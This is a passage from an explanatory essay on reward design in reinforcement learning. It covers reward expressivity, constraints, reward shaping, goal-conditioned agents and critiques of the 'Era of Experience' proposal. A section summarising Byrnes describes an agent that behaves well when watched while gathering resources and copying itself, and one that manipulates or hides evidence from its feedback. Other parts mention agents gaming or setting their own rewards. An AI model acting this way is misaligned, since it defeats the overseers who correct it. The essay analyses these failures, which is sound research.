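for some margin ε above 0. The designer's usual reward pays 0.8 on average for an attempt at cleaning, 1 for resting and 0 for spilling. The two policies are then worth 9.76 and 4.65, as before, so it passes. Each comparison in Alice's task gives one such line, and linear programming, a standard method for problems made of such lines, finds the rewards with the largest margin. If no margin above 0 is possible, no reward expresses the task.

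For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares each one only with its unacceptable neighbours, which differ from it in a single state. This reduces the number of comparisons, because with ten states and three actions there are 59,049 deterministic policies but each has only 20 neighbours. Comparing neighbours is enough because any policy can be turned into a best one by changing one action at a time, without ever lowering the value. If such a sequence starts at an unacceptable policy, it must eventually reach an acceptable one, and the policy just before that is an unacceptable neighbour at least as good as the starting policy. So if the acceptable policies are better than all their unacceptable neighbours, they are better than every other unacceptable policy too.

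The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the length of Alice's task description, but that description would be enormously long if it ranked every policy. If she may use only a few fixed reward values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method. She also has to know which environment Bob is in, because some tasks have a reward that works in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

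Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets couldn't be expressed by any reward. More sets were expressible under the looser criterion, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially built examples. But real tasks probably don't look like random sets of policies, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a designer would run into the problem.

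Another experiment used a small grid with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, which never steer forward next to the fire and rely on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs, Q-learning quickly found one of them with the algorithm's reward. With the usual reward, 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, Q-learning settled on slightly different behaviour. The comparison makes the algorithm's reward look better than it is, because Alice had to know the acceptable policies to produce it and could have programmed one of them directly.

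### Limits on an average

Adding memory can repair a violation of the fifth axiom but not of the first four, because any reward, even one computed from the complete history, gives an expected utility and therefore satisfies those four.

Constrained problems are the clearest case. The designer has several rewards and wants as much as possible of one while keeping the expected total of each of the others above some floor. Bowling and colleagues give an example with two actions, L and R, taken twice. Their table lists the totals of the two rewards, which one could think of as work done (r₁) and safety (r₂):

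| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The designer wants to maximize expected r₁ while keeping expected r₂ at or above 0. Option A is a coin toss between RL and RR, and option B is LL for certain. A has an expected r₁ of 0.5 and an expected r₂ of 0, so it is allowed. The designer prefers it to B, which has a higher expected r₁ of 1 but is ruled out by its expected r₂ of −1.

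Each option can be mixed half and half with RR. The mixture with A has an expected r₁ of 0.25 and an expected r₂ of 0.5, and the mixture with B has 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures are allowed, so the designer now prefers the one with B because its expected r₁ is higher. This reversal violates independence, which requires that mixing both options with the same third option doesn't change their order.

Bowling and colleagues also use the table to argue that constraints break continuity, but they treat RR as forbidden, although its r₂ is 1. Their conclusion still holds with different options. A is better than RR, which is better than the forbidden LL. Any gamble between A and LL that gives LL some chance has a negative expected r₂, so it is worse than RR, while A for certain is better. Continuity requires some chance of LL at which the gamble is exactly as good as RR, and there is none.

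Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example where merging the rewards into one by weighting them fails. From the left state, an agent can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. In the right state, it earns 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the expected constrained reward must be at least 0. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, the best policy in the left state is to stay with probability 2/3, which gives an expected main reward of 0.5. Always staying gives 0.25, and always moving breaks the constraint.

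An ordinary reward always has a deterministic best policy, so no single reward makes this randomised policy the only best one. The natural way to merge the two rewards is to add them. The sum is 0 for staying and 1 − 1 = 0 for moving, so all policies score equally, including those that break the constraint.

One can answer that such preferences aren't rational. Suppose the designer accepts the coin toss between LL and RR, and the coin selects LL. The designer now faces LL for certain, which is forbidden, and would like to swap it for A. I find this argument fairly convincing for a single robot, but less so for a thousand. About half will do LL and half RR, so the fleet as a whole will come very close to its safety target, which may be all that a regulator requires.

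If the designer cares about each accident rather than the average, one reward with a fixed penalty per accident is enough. If the average matters, the designer needs to keep the rewards separate. That needn't make the problem much harder, because linear programming can find the best randomised policy when the rewards share a discount factor. But many customers and engineers dislike machines that act randomly, and Szepesvári shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard.

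### Risk and memory

A designer may also care how much the return varies. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between an action with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1. Suppose the two random rewards are equally likely and the designer scores each policy by the mean of its return minus four times the variance of its return.

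An agent that always takes the 1 ends up with a total of 1 or 2. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so it scores 0.5. An agent that takes the opposite of what it was randomly given always totals 1 and scores 1. This second policy needs memory, and no memoryless policy scores above 0.5. Since an ordinary MDP always has a memoryless best policy, no Markov reward on the original states will produce the behaviour the designer wants.

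Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and recommend adding the first reward to the state. The agent can then earn 1 for taking the opposite action. The agent needs access to this record because it has to act on it, whereas in the soap example it was enough for the designer to keep the record.

This produces the right best policy but doesn't fully represent the designer's preferences, because the variance penalty also breaks independence. A certain total of 1 scores 1, and an even gamble between 1 and 2 scores 0.5. Mixing each option half and half with a certain total of 2 turns the first into the even gamble, which scores 0.5. The second now gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 2 with probability 0.75, and scores 1.75 − 4 × 0.1875 = 1. Mixing has therefore reversed the order of the two options, and adding memory can't correct this.

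Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) write in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives, and they cite the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of one million from each option in the first pair gives the second pair, so the two preferences together violate independence.

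But a designer can dislike risk without violating anything. If the utility of a history is the square root of its total reward, a guaranteed total of 1 has a utility of 1, while an even gamble between 0 and 2 has an expected utility of only about 0.71. The state then has to include the running total, so that the reward at each step can be the increase in its square root. Abel and Ho mention recent work that tracks such a total, called a stock, to handle goals like keeping a return within a given range.

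Bowling and colleagues' general answer to evidence that people violate the axioms is that people's behavior is distinct from their goals. This explains violations that are mistakes, but not those of someone who has had the Allais paradox explained to them and still stands by both choices.

### Goods that cannot be compared

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan doubt that people always do, and draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has argued that some values can't be compared. Their examples are happiness versus justice and a walk on the beach versus breakfast. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

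Being unable to compare two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is exactly indifferent between a clean but scratched floor and a dirty but intact one would choose the scratched floor if it came with a bottle of soap, but someone who can't compare the two might still be unable to choose.

A reward cannot leave a pair unranked. The Alice and Bob study partly addresses this by allowing partial rankings, so the reward has to match only the comparisons Alice made. The algorithm fills in the rest arbitrarily. Bob will act on the added comparisons as readily as on Alice's own, so this works only if Alice doesn't mind how the gaps are filled.

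Another response is to give up on a single number. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Miura that several Markov rewards together can express more tasks than one can. The soap and vinegar task shows how. Let one reward pay 1 for each use of soap and another pay 1 for each use of vinegar, with a discount of 0.9 per wash:

| Morning | Evening | Value in soap | Value in vinegar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
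| soap | vinegar | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| vinegar | soap | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| soap | soap | 10 | 0 |
| vinegar | vinegar | 0 | 10 |

If the robot doesn't randomise, a floor of 4.7 on each value admits exactly the two acceptable policies, without any change to the states. But a robot could toss a coin on the first morning to choose a product, then use that product forever. Its expected values are 5 and 5, so it passes, though it never does what Alice wants. Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra expressiveness always means giving up at least one axiom, which here is again independence.

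When goods are kept separate, the agent still has to choose between an option that is better for happiness and one that is better for justice. A designer can set floors, as above, or put one reward strictly first and use the next only to break ties. The second method gives up continuity, and both still compare the goods, but more crudely than a trade-off rate would. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want designers to know what they give up by using reward and to be open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't ask anyone to abandon reward.

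### The view from evolution

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate two of the axioms. They question whether the Markov Reward Theorem covers organisms' goals, but they don't dispute the theorem itself.

On completeness, Hamidi and Deacon argue that an organism's ultimate goal is to persist and replicate, and that evolution produces many ways of doing so that nobody can rank; grass, for example, is neither better nor worse than grasshoppers. This doesn't seem to me to bear on completeness, which is about one agent's preferences. A grasshopper could have complete preferences even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass. Hamidi and Deacon also say that evolution has no purposes, in which case it has no preferences that could be incomplete.

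Hamidi and Deacon's case against independence is better. An animal has many drives, such as keeping its temperature and acidity within bounds. They accept that this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and the state can include weights that change with circumstances. But they argue that a drive with lethal limits is a threshold to meet, not a quantity to maximise. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a set limit faces a constrained problem, and its best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage.

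This breaks independence only when the threshold limits the *probability* of death. If dying simply ends the animal's stream of rewards, death is an event in a history, and a single reward can represent the trade-off between death and food. Even a goal of pure survival can be written as an expected utility, with a value of 1 if the animal is alive at the end and 0 if it isn't. Hamidi and Deacon cite findings that individual dopamine neurons carry different signals, and that artificial agents with several competing "selves" did better in changing environments than agents with one reward. Those findings suggest that separate drives are useful for learning, but an agent with separate drives could still make choices that fit a single reward.

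### Other languages for goals

In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (September 2026), Abel and Ho treat the dispute as one about languages. Rewards are the syntax (the symbols and the rules for combining them), and preferences over policies are what the symbols mean. One can then ask what any goal language can express and how easy it is to work with.

Abel and Ho compare eleven languages for expressing goals. They judge that average reward, constraints, risk-sensitive objectives, strictly ordered rewards and temporal logic (formulas such as "visit the charger, then never enter the kitchen") can all express goals that a Markov reward can't. Tracking the full distribution of returns instead of only the mean can help an agent learn, but it doesn't expand the goals the agent can express if it still ranks policies by the mean. Markov reward's main advantage is computational, because methods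 based on the Bellman equation work on it directly. By contrast, Abel and Ho list the computational properties of "satisficing" goals, which ask only for a good enough result, as unknown.

They also look at how goals combine. Imagine a rat whose best route to a big piece of cheese curves one way to collect a small blue piece, and on another occasion curves the other way to collect a small pink piece. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. If the rat combines the goals before planning, it can collect all three. Rewards are easy to combine this way, because a designer can add two reward functions and let the agent work out a new policy for the sum.

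## Why is the reward settled before learning starts?

Alice had to choose her reward before Bob took a single step, and most research works the same way. As Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, observes, researchers presume that a meaningful reward is available at every moment, in any environment the agent might enter. Usually somebody has written a function that produces it. The case for settling that function in advance goes roughly like this:

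1. Nobody can call an action optimal except relative to some reward.
2. The values an agent learns are estimates of returns under one particular reward, so they go stale if it changes.
3. The purpose belongs to the designer and not to the agent, so the agent shouldn't choose or alter it.
4. A reward is a function of states and actions, so whoever writes one has to know what the states and actions are.
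5. The designer must therefore foresee, before learning starts, the situations that matter.

The points about optimality, stale values and the designer's purpose support the fixed-goal assumption. The point about states and actions supports the known-domain assumption. All four are partly true, but together they don't establish the conclusion.

### Does the goal have to stay the same?

Optimality depends on the reward, as the cleaning robot's mistyped reward showed. Mathewson notes that a single reward outside the agent also lets researchers compare several agents fairly. Both points imply that there must be some standard whenever somebody judges the agent, but not that the standard must stay the same from start to finish.

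Engineers often revise a reward partway through a project. Mathewson recalls that Sony's researchers, when training an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, first rewarded it for progress around the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect that reward without risking a collision, so they added a reward for passing. Their aim throughout was to win races, and they changed the reward because it had expressed that aim badly.

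Values learned under an old reward can keep misleading the robot after the reward is corrected. Suppose it has trained under the mistyped reward, which gives 1 for a dirty floor, until its table holds the correct values for that reward, which are 5.81 for spilling, 5.23 for resting and 5.35 for cleaning. The designer then fixes the mistake. If the robot always takes the action with the highest entry, the learning rate is 0.1 and every attempt at cleaning succeeds, it will spill sixteen more times before the entry for spilling falls below the one for resting. Shrinking learning rates like those in Watkins and Dayan's proof slow the correction further, because after a thousand updates an entry may move only about a thousandth of the way towards the next target.

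But only the values become outdated. Cleaning still works with probability 0.8, so a robot that had estimated this probability could solve the Bellman equation again with the new reward and immediately stop spilling. Stored experience also remains usable. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hindsight Experience Replay* that an agent's goal influences its actions but not how the environment responds to them, so a program can replay old steps with new rewards. Changing the reward therefore requires some relearning, which becomes impractical only if the reward changes faster than the agent can relearn.

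It makes sense to keep the reward out of the agent's reach, because a robot that could set its own reward would do best to set it as high as possible and ignore the floor. This is a reason to prevent changes by the agent, but not by the designer or anyone else with a say in the reward. Mathewson worries that the people who write rewards may not be the people who live with the results, and adds that people "sometimes disagree with themselves from one day to the next". So a reward that was right at the start may need to change even if nobody made a mistake.

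### Does the designer need a list?

Abel and colleagues explicitly assume a known domain, with Alice's states and actions "already determined". A function needs a domain, but the designer doesn't have to list everything in it. The rule "1 if the camera detects no dirt" covers every image the camera will ever produce, including images of floors that nobody has imagined. This is a problem because the rule can cover situations that nobody has considered.

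Even Go required a decision of this kind. The programs that mastered it received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but human rule sets disagree in rare cases about who has won. Mathewson notes that AlphaGo's developers used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game. The developers could settle every case because people had invented the game. According to Mathewson, handwritten rewards have succeeded because researchers have mostly used them in environments that people also wrote, whereas "we do not program the world".

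The known-domain and fixed-goal assumptions are independent. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) studies an agent that starts out unaware of some relevant variables and actions, but assumes in a footnote that the agent's preferences are "deterministic and stationary". Conversely, a designer with a complete list of states can still change the reward.

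### Four degrees of ignorance

An agent can lack knowledge in several ways, and ordinary learning methods deal with all but the last of these:

| Degree | The robot's situation | What the robot can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| known dynamics | It knows that cleaning works with probability 0.8. | solve the Bellman equation |
| unknown dynamics | It knows that cleaning may fail, but not how often. | count successes and failures |
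| hidden state | It knows that the floor is clean or dirty, but its sensor is sometimes wrong. | keep a probability for each state and update it |
| unawareness | There is a rug on the floor, and its model contains no rugs. | nothing, until something brings rugs into the model |

When the state is hidden, evidence changes the robot's probabilities in a predictable way. If the robot starts out thinking the floor is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and its sensor is right 90% of the time, a reading of "clean" raises the probability of a clean floor to 0.9. A second, independent reading of "clean" raises it to about 0.99. A robot that is unaware of the rug has no probability that the rug is ruined, not even a very low one, so it has nothing to update.

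Innes and Lascarides give a medical example. An agent prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects because the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. The agent may have learned a lot about how other factors affect the drug, but it had no variable for the trait, so it couldn't have tested for it. The agent now has to add new hypotheses, whereas standard methods only adjust the probabilities of a fixed set.

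Innes and Lascarides give two reasons not to treat unawareness as an extreme case of hidden state, with an infinite supply of unnamed states held in reserve. Existing models of this kind don't cover the discovery of a new *action*. The reserve states also have no meaning that a person would recognise, so the agent can't easily explain its decisions or ask an expert a useful question. Both seem to be good reasons to keep the categories separate, though a better model might remove the first.

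### A clean floor with a ruined rug

Suppose the floor is clean but the rug on it is ruined. If the robot's sensor reports only "clean" or "dirty", the robot treats this as an ordinary clean floor, worth 10. If the sensor also reports the damage, the robot's table has no row for that reading, so the program must either stop or add a row with a default entry, such as 0.

A default in the reward is more serious than one in the table of values, which does little harm because learning will replace it. If the designer's program gives a reward of 0 in any state that isn't on the list, and nobody can repair the rug, then every action is worth 0 once the rug is damaged, and the robot has no reason to avoid spilling.

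Large problems need a function approximator, a formula with adjustable weights that estimates values for states the agent has never visited. A small one for the robot could be

V = 9.76 + 0.24 × (floor clean) + w × (rug ruined)

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it isn't. The first two numbers reproduce the correct values for dirty and clean floors. The usual learning rule changes a weight in proportion to its input, and "rug ruined" was 0 throughout training, so w is still at its random starting value. If that happens to be 0.3, the formula gives a clean floor with a ruined rug a value of 10.3, more than if the rug were intact. If it is −0.5, the value is 9.5. Nobody chose either number.

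Experience will correct w, but only to match the reward. The reward is 1 for any step that ends with a clean floor, whatever has happened to the rug, so w goes to 0. Suppose the designer then fits a stiff brush that always gets the floor clean but ruins the rug. Using it on a dirty floor has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, compared with 9.76 for ordinary cleaning, so the robot will ruin the rug for a gain of 0.24. Its model now includes the rug and all its values are correct, but the designer has never decided how much the rug matters.

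### A person with a button

A formula may not be necessary, because a person could watch the robot and press a button when it does well. They could withhold the reward when it ruins a rug, even if they had never thought about rugs before. Mathewson lists several such methods, including TAMER, in which a person's feedback shapes the agent's behaviour directly, and others that use comparisons, sketches or spoken instructions.

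This is a good answer to the claim that the designer must foresee everything, because the person can judge a situation when it arises. It works less well for irreversible damage, since the person judges only after the first rug is ruined. It also fails if the person doesn't notice the damage, perhaps because it is under the sofa. And the designer still settles in advance that the agent will maximise button presses.

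The people giving rewards are also sometimes "noisy, lazy, and/or inconsistent", according to Mathewson, who says that these methods therefore often train a model of the person's rewards to smooth out the signal. That model is another function approximator, so if nobody judged a ruined rug during its training, the reward it outputs for one is again a number that nobody chose. Replacing the person with a sensor brings back the original problem, because a dirt sensor wired to the reward is a fixed formula implemented in hardware.

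### Goals as inputs

Many agents receive their goal as an input, so one trained agent can pursue many goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993. HORDE, a system from 2011, used a separate value function for each goal and updated all of them from the same experience. In 2015, universal value function approximators replaced these separate functions with a single network that takes both a state and a goal as input and can generalise to new goals.

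For the cleaning robot, the goal g could be "clean" or "dirty", with a reward of 1 for each step that ends with the floor in that state. The robot learns a separate set of values for each goal. If the designer switches the goal, the robot uses the other set and acts correctly on the next step, instead of spilling sixteen more times.

Training such an agent can be hard if it rarely reaches its goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of n bits. The agent flips one bit at a time and receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so the agent practically never finds the target and receives only −1.

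Hindsight experience replay treats each failed attempt as if the row of bits it ended on had been the target all along. The attempt then counts as a success, and the agent learns something about how to reach that row. The paper compares this to a hockey player who shoots to the right of the net and learns how to score if the net were further right. A standard deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, solved the problem only up to 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it solved it up to 50. The method also taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and the resulting policies worked on a physical arm.

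All these goals still come with a scoring rule that somebody wrote beforehand. In the hindsight algorithm, the user must supply the reward function r(s, a, g) before the first attempt. Each goal has a test that gives 1 in states that satisfy the goal and 0 in all others. For the arm, the test is whether the object is within a set distance of the target, so an arm that knocked a glass off the table on the way would still pass. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning at several timescales, includes a reward function in its definition of a goal, along with a vector that identifies the goal and a "continuation function" that sets the timescale.

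Adding the goal g to the state turns the whole family of rewards into one reward function on a larger MDP, so the designer has fixed a single rule that covers every g. Instructions in ordinary language allow a much wider range of goals, but a person or a program still has to decide whether the agent followed the instruction.

### Rewards that adapt to the user

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want to let the scoring rule change as well. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data, and they object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", such as an expert's rating of a cake recipe that nobody has baked. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences in the environment, such as exam results, carbon dioxide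 levels or a report from somebody who has eaten the cake.

Users couldn't steer an assistant that had a single signal of this sort. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who asks to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The process has two levels. The agent maximises the network's reward, and the user's reports of how satisfied they are serve as feedback for adjusting the network to increase that satisfaction.

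They argue that this makes a bad reward correctable. An agent that maximised paperclips would worry people, and the reward could change in response before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They say people already do this with each other, revising a target when they see others gaming it. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Silver and Sutton keep much of the fixed-goal assumption. In a footnote, they write that one may view the human feedback as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective, and the adjustable reward as a means of maximising it. On this view, the goal of pleasing the user stays fixed even when the reward for heart rate or exam results changes.

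In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful agents will learn mostly from experience but thinks this plan for their motives would fail. Developers today train an agent, watch it, fix the reward or the environment when it misbehaves, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but a sufficiently good planner would anticipate being corrected and plan around it. It might behave well under observation while gathering resources and copying itself elsewhere. The paperclip example assumes that people notice the problem in time and that the agent lets them fix it.

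On Byrnes's reading, which comes with "a big 'if'", user feedback sets the weights on perhaps 100 measured quantities, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. Byrnes argues that if every possible weighting leads to dangerous behaviour, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help.

The cleaning robot has a harmless version of the same problem. Suppose its reward combines cleanliness, battery use and noise. The user complains about the rug and the weights change, but no weighting directly rewards keeping the rug intact. At best, the robot might avoid the stiff brush because it is noisy, and so spare the rug by accident. Adding the user's satisfaction as a fourth signal would account for damage to the rug, but the robot could then also earn reward by hiding the damage.

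Byrnes argues from examples, not a proof, that every option is bad, and Silver and Sutton's network could compute far more than a weighted sum. But a larger space of rewards helps only if it contains a safe one and the feedback leads to it before the agent learns to manipulate that feedback. Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't show that either condition holds. Limiting the reward to the next hour, for example, would weaken the incentive for elaborate schemes, but as Byrnes notes, it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

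Even a correct reward might not be enough, because an agent chooses plans by its learned values, which can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug even though their brain's reward system would reinforce taking it. Refusing may be good for the person, but this kind of difference between values and reward makes an agent's aims hard to predict from its reward.

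Byrnes limits the argument to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning, unlike the language models of early 2025, which got most of theirs from human text. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now trying to build such agents, with "no pre-training, no human data", according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, since some people are both very capable and kind, and something in the human brain's reward system must make kindness feel worthwhile. Nobody yet knows how it does this. Byrnes wants anyone proposing a reward function to write it out as pseudocode and look for ways it could go wrong, and has since called for reward function design to become its own research field.

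## How do people design rewards?

A designer who writes out a reward function in full, as Byrnes asks, must first decide whether to give the agent their own reward. An agent that can't plan far ahead or remember much may do better by the designer's standard with a different one. Much of reward design consists of changing the reward to help the agent learn, but careless changes can stop it from learning what the designer wants.

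### A different reward for a limited agent

In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 one step later, waiting is better at a discount of 0.9. But an agent that looks only one step ahead compares 1 with 0 and takes the 1. If the designer gives the agent a reward of 1.8 for waiting, it waits, and the designer gets the better outcome.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized this idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. The designer has an agent with a particular way of learning, a range of environments it might face, and a set of reward functions to choose from. A "fitness function" scores the agent's whole history by the designer's standard. To judge a reward function, the designer puts the agent in a randomly drawn environment, lets it learn from that reward for a lifetime, and scores the resulting history by fitness. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected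 fitness. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call finding it the optimal reward problem. Because the score includes the time the agent spends learning, a reward function that helps the agent learn quickly can score higher than one that matches the designer's goal exactly.

In one experiment, a Q-learning agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it isn't hungry. A meal satisfies it for one step, but it can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

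| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |

Water adds nothing to fitness, yet every reward that beat the best reward based only on food also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small (the gap of 0.04 in the top row). When the reward for quenching thirst was too large, the agent drank so often that it didn't eat enough.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) traces such gains to the agent's limits. In its simulations, a bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. It may have to plan eight steps ahead to reach the next worm. A bird that plans fewer steps ahead often sees no reward in any direction and wanders at random. An extra reward for actions it hasn't taken recently makes it search systematically, and in some cases this helped as much as planning two steps further. A bird that could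 plan eight steps or more gained nothing from the extra reward, since the designer's reward already led it to the best behaviour.

In a second version, the bird can't see a worm until it lands on it. The average results, converted to worms eaten in 200,000 steps, were:

| Bird | Worms eaten |
| --- | --- |
| rewarded only for worms | about 2 |
| moving at random | 1,200 |
| also rewarded for actions not taken recently | 14,900 |
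| able to keep track of where the worm might be | 23,060 |

The reward for worms matches the designer's goal exactly, but this bird would have met that goal better with a different reward. Sorg and colleagues found the better reward by simulating many candidates and scoring each by how well the bird met the designer's goal. Designers who can't run such a search have to guess which reward will work best.

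### A bonus for cleaning

People often reward an agent for signs of progress, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

The cleaning robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 2 whenever a dirty floor becomes clean. For a robot that spills at every opportunity, the Bellman equations are now

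V(clean) = 0 + 0.9 × V(dirty)

V(dirty) = 0.8 × (1 + 2 + 0.9 × V(clean)) + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(dirty)

The dirty floor has a value of 13.95 and the clean floor has a value of 12.56. Resting on a clean floor never earns the bonus, so it is still worth 10. Because that is less than 12.56, the robot will spill and clean forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

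γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′. Their theorem says that a policy is optimal with the addition if and only if it is optimal without it. For the robot, a potential of 2.22 on the clean floor and 0 on the dirty one keeps the bonus of 2 for cleaning, because 0.9 × 2.22 = 2. It also changes the reward for other steps:

| Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
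| dirty to clean | 2 | 2 |
| dirty to dirty | 0 | 0 |
| clean to clean | 0 | −0.22 |
| clean to dirty | 0 | −2.22 |

If the robot spills right after cleaning, it loses 2.22 one step later, which after discounting is worth exactly 2 at the time of the bonus. If it rests instead, it loses 0.22 at every later step, and these losses also total 2 after discounting. Either way, the losses cancel the whole bonus. From a clean floor, endless spilling is now worth 1.96 and resting 7.78, so resting is again the better choice.

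The proof rests on the same cancellation. Along any history that starts in state s₀, the additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ² × [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term cancels except −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence. Every policy's value in a state s therefore drops by the same amount, Φ(s), as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. So the addition preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best.

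Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure any other kind of addition will preserve the best policy. With the robot's present mop, a plain bonus is harmless up to 1.39. If the designer then fits a mop that always works, the limit drops to 1.11, and a bonus of 1.2, which was safe before, gives the robot a reason to spill. The designer doesn't need to recheck a potential-based bonus when the mop changes.

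Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value function. With Φ at 10 for the clean floor and 9.76 for the dirty one, resting and cleaning both earn 0 on average, and an agent that makes a spill immediately loses 1.22. Even an agent that looked only one step ahead would then behave correctly. Using this potential is also a safe way to give the hint that went wrong in Marklund and colleagues' example, where the designer rewarded the agent simply for being in a high-value state. If the designer knew the value function, the agent would have little left to learn, so in practice the potential is an estimate. For instance, on a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

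The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the additions have the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the starting entries of the Q-table. This can help a robot that starts with a table of zeros, happens to try spilling first and then never tries resting. With the potential, both clean-floor entries in effect start at 2.22. At a learning rate of 0.5, a first spill lowers the entry for spilling to 1.79, so the robot rests next time and keeps resting.

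But Müller and Kudenko (2025) emphasise in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit depends on the starting values. If all the robot's entries start at −10, a first spill raises the entry for spilling to −9.71. The entry for resting stays at −10, so the robot spills forever despite the same potential.

### What driving researchers rewarded

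Few designers seem to take these precautions. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. At least 13 used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Penalising lane changes would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail. Eight of those used shaping, and none of the eight discussed whether the shaping was safe or separated it from the true reward.

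The review lists eight checks for reward designers. A reward that fails any of the first five is flawed, while failing any of the last three is only a warning sign.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Driving papers affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| shaping | the reward pays for a way of driving, not a result | 13 of 19 |
| ordering | a drive that people think worse gets the higher return | 7 of 9 |
| risk | the reward accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 |
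| loopholes | the trained agent earns reward by doing something unwanted | one clear case |
| missing outcomes | the reward omits something people care about | 10 of 10 |
| redundancy | two parts of the reward measure the same outcome | not counted |
| trial and error | the designer adjusted the reward until the agent did well | 8 of 8 |
| incomplete description | the paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount | 9 of 10 |

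For the ordering check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway with one that stays parked. They could calculate the returns for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the car that crashed a higher return. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox shows how easily this happens. A car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing gets 3, while the parked car gets 0.

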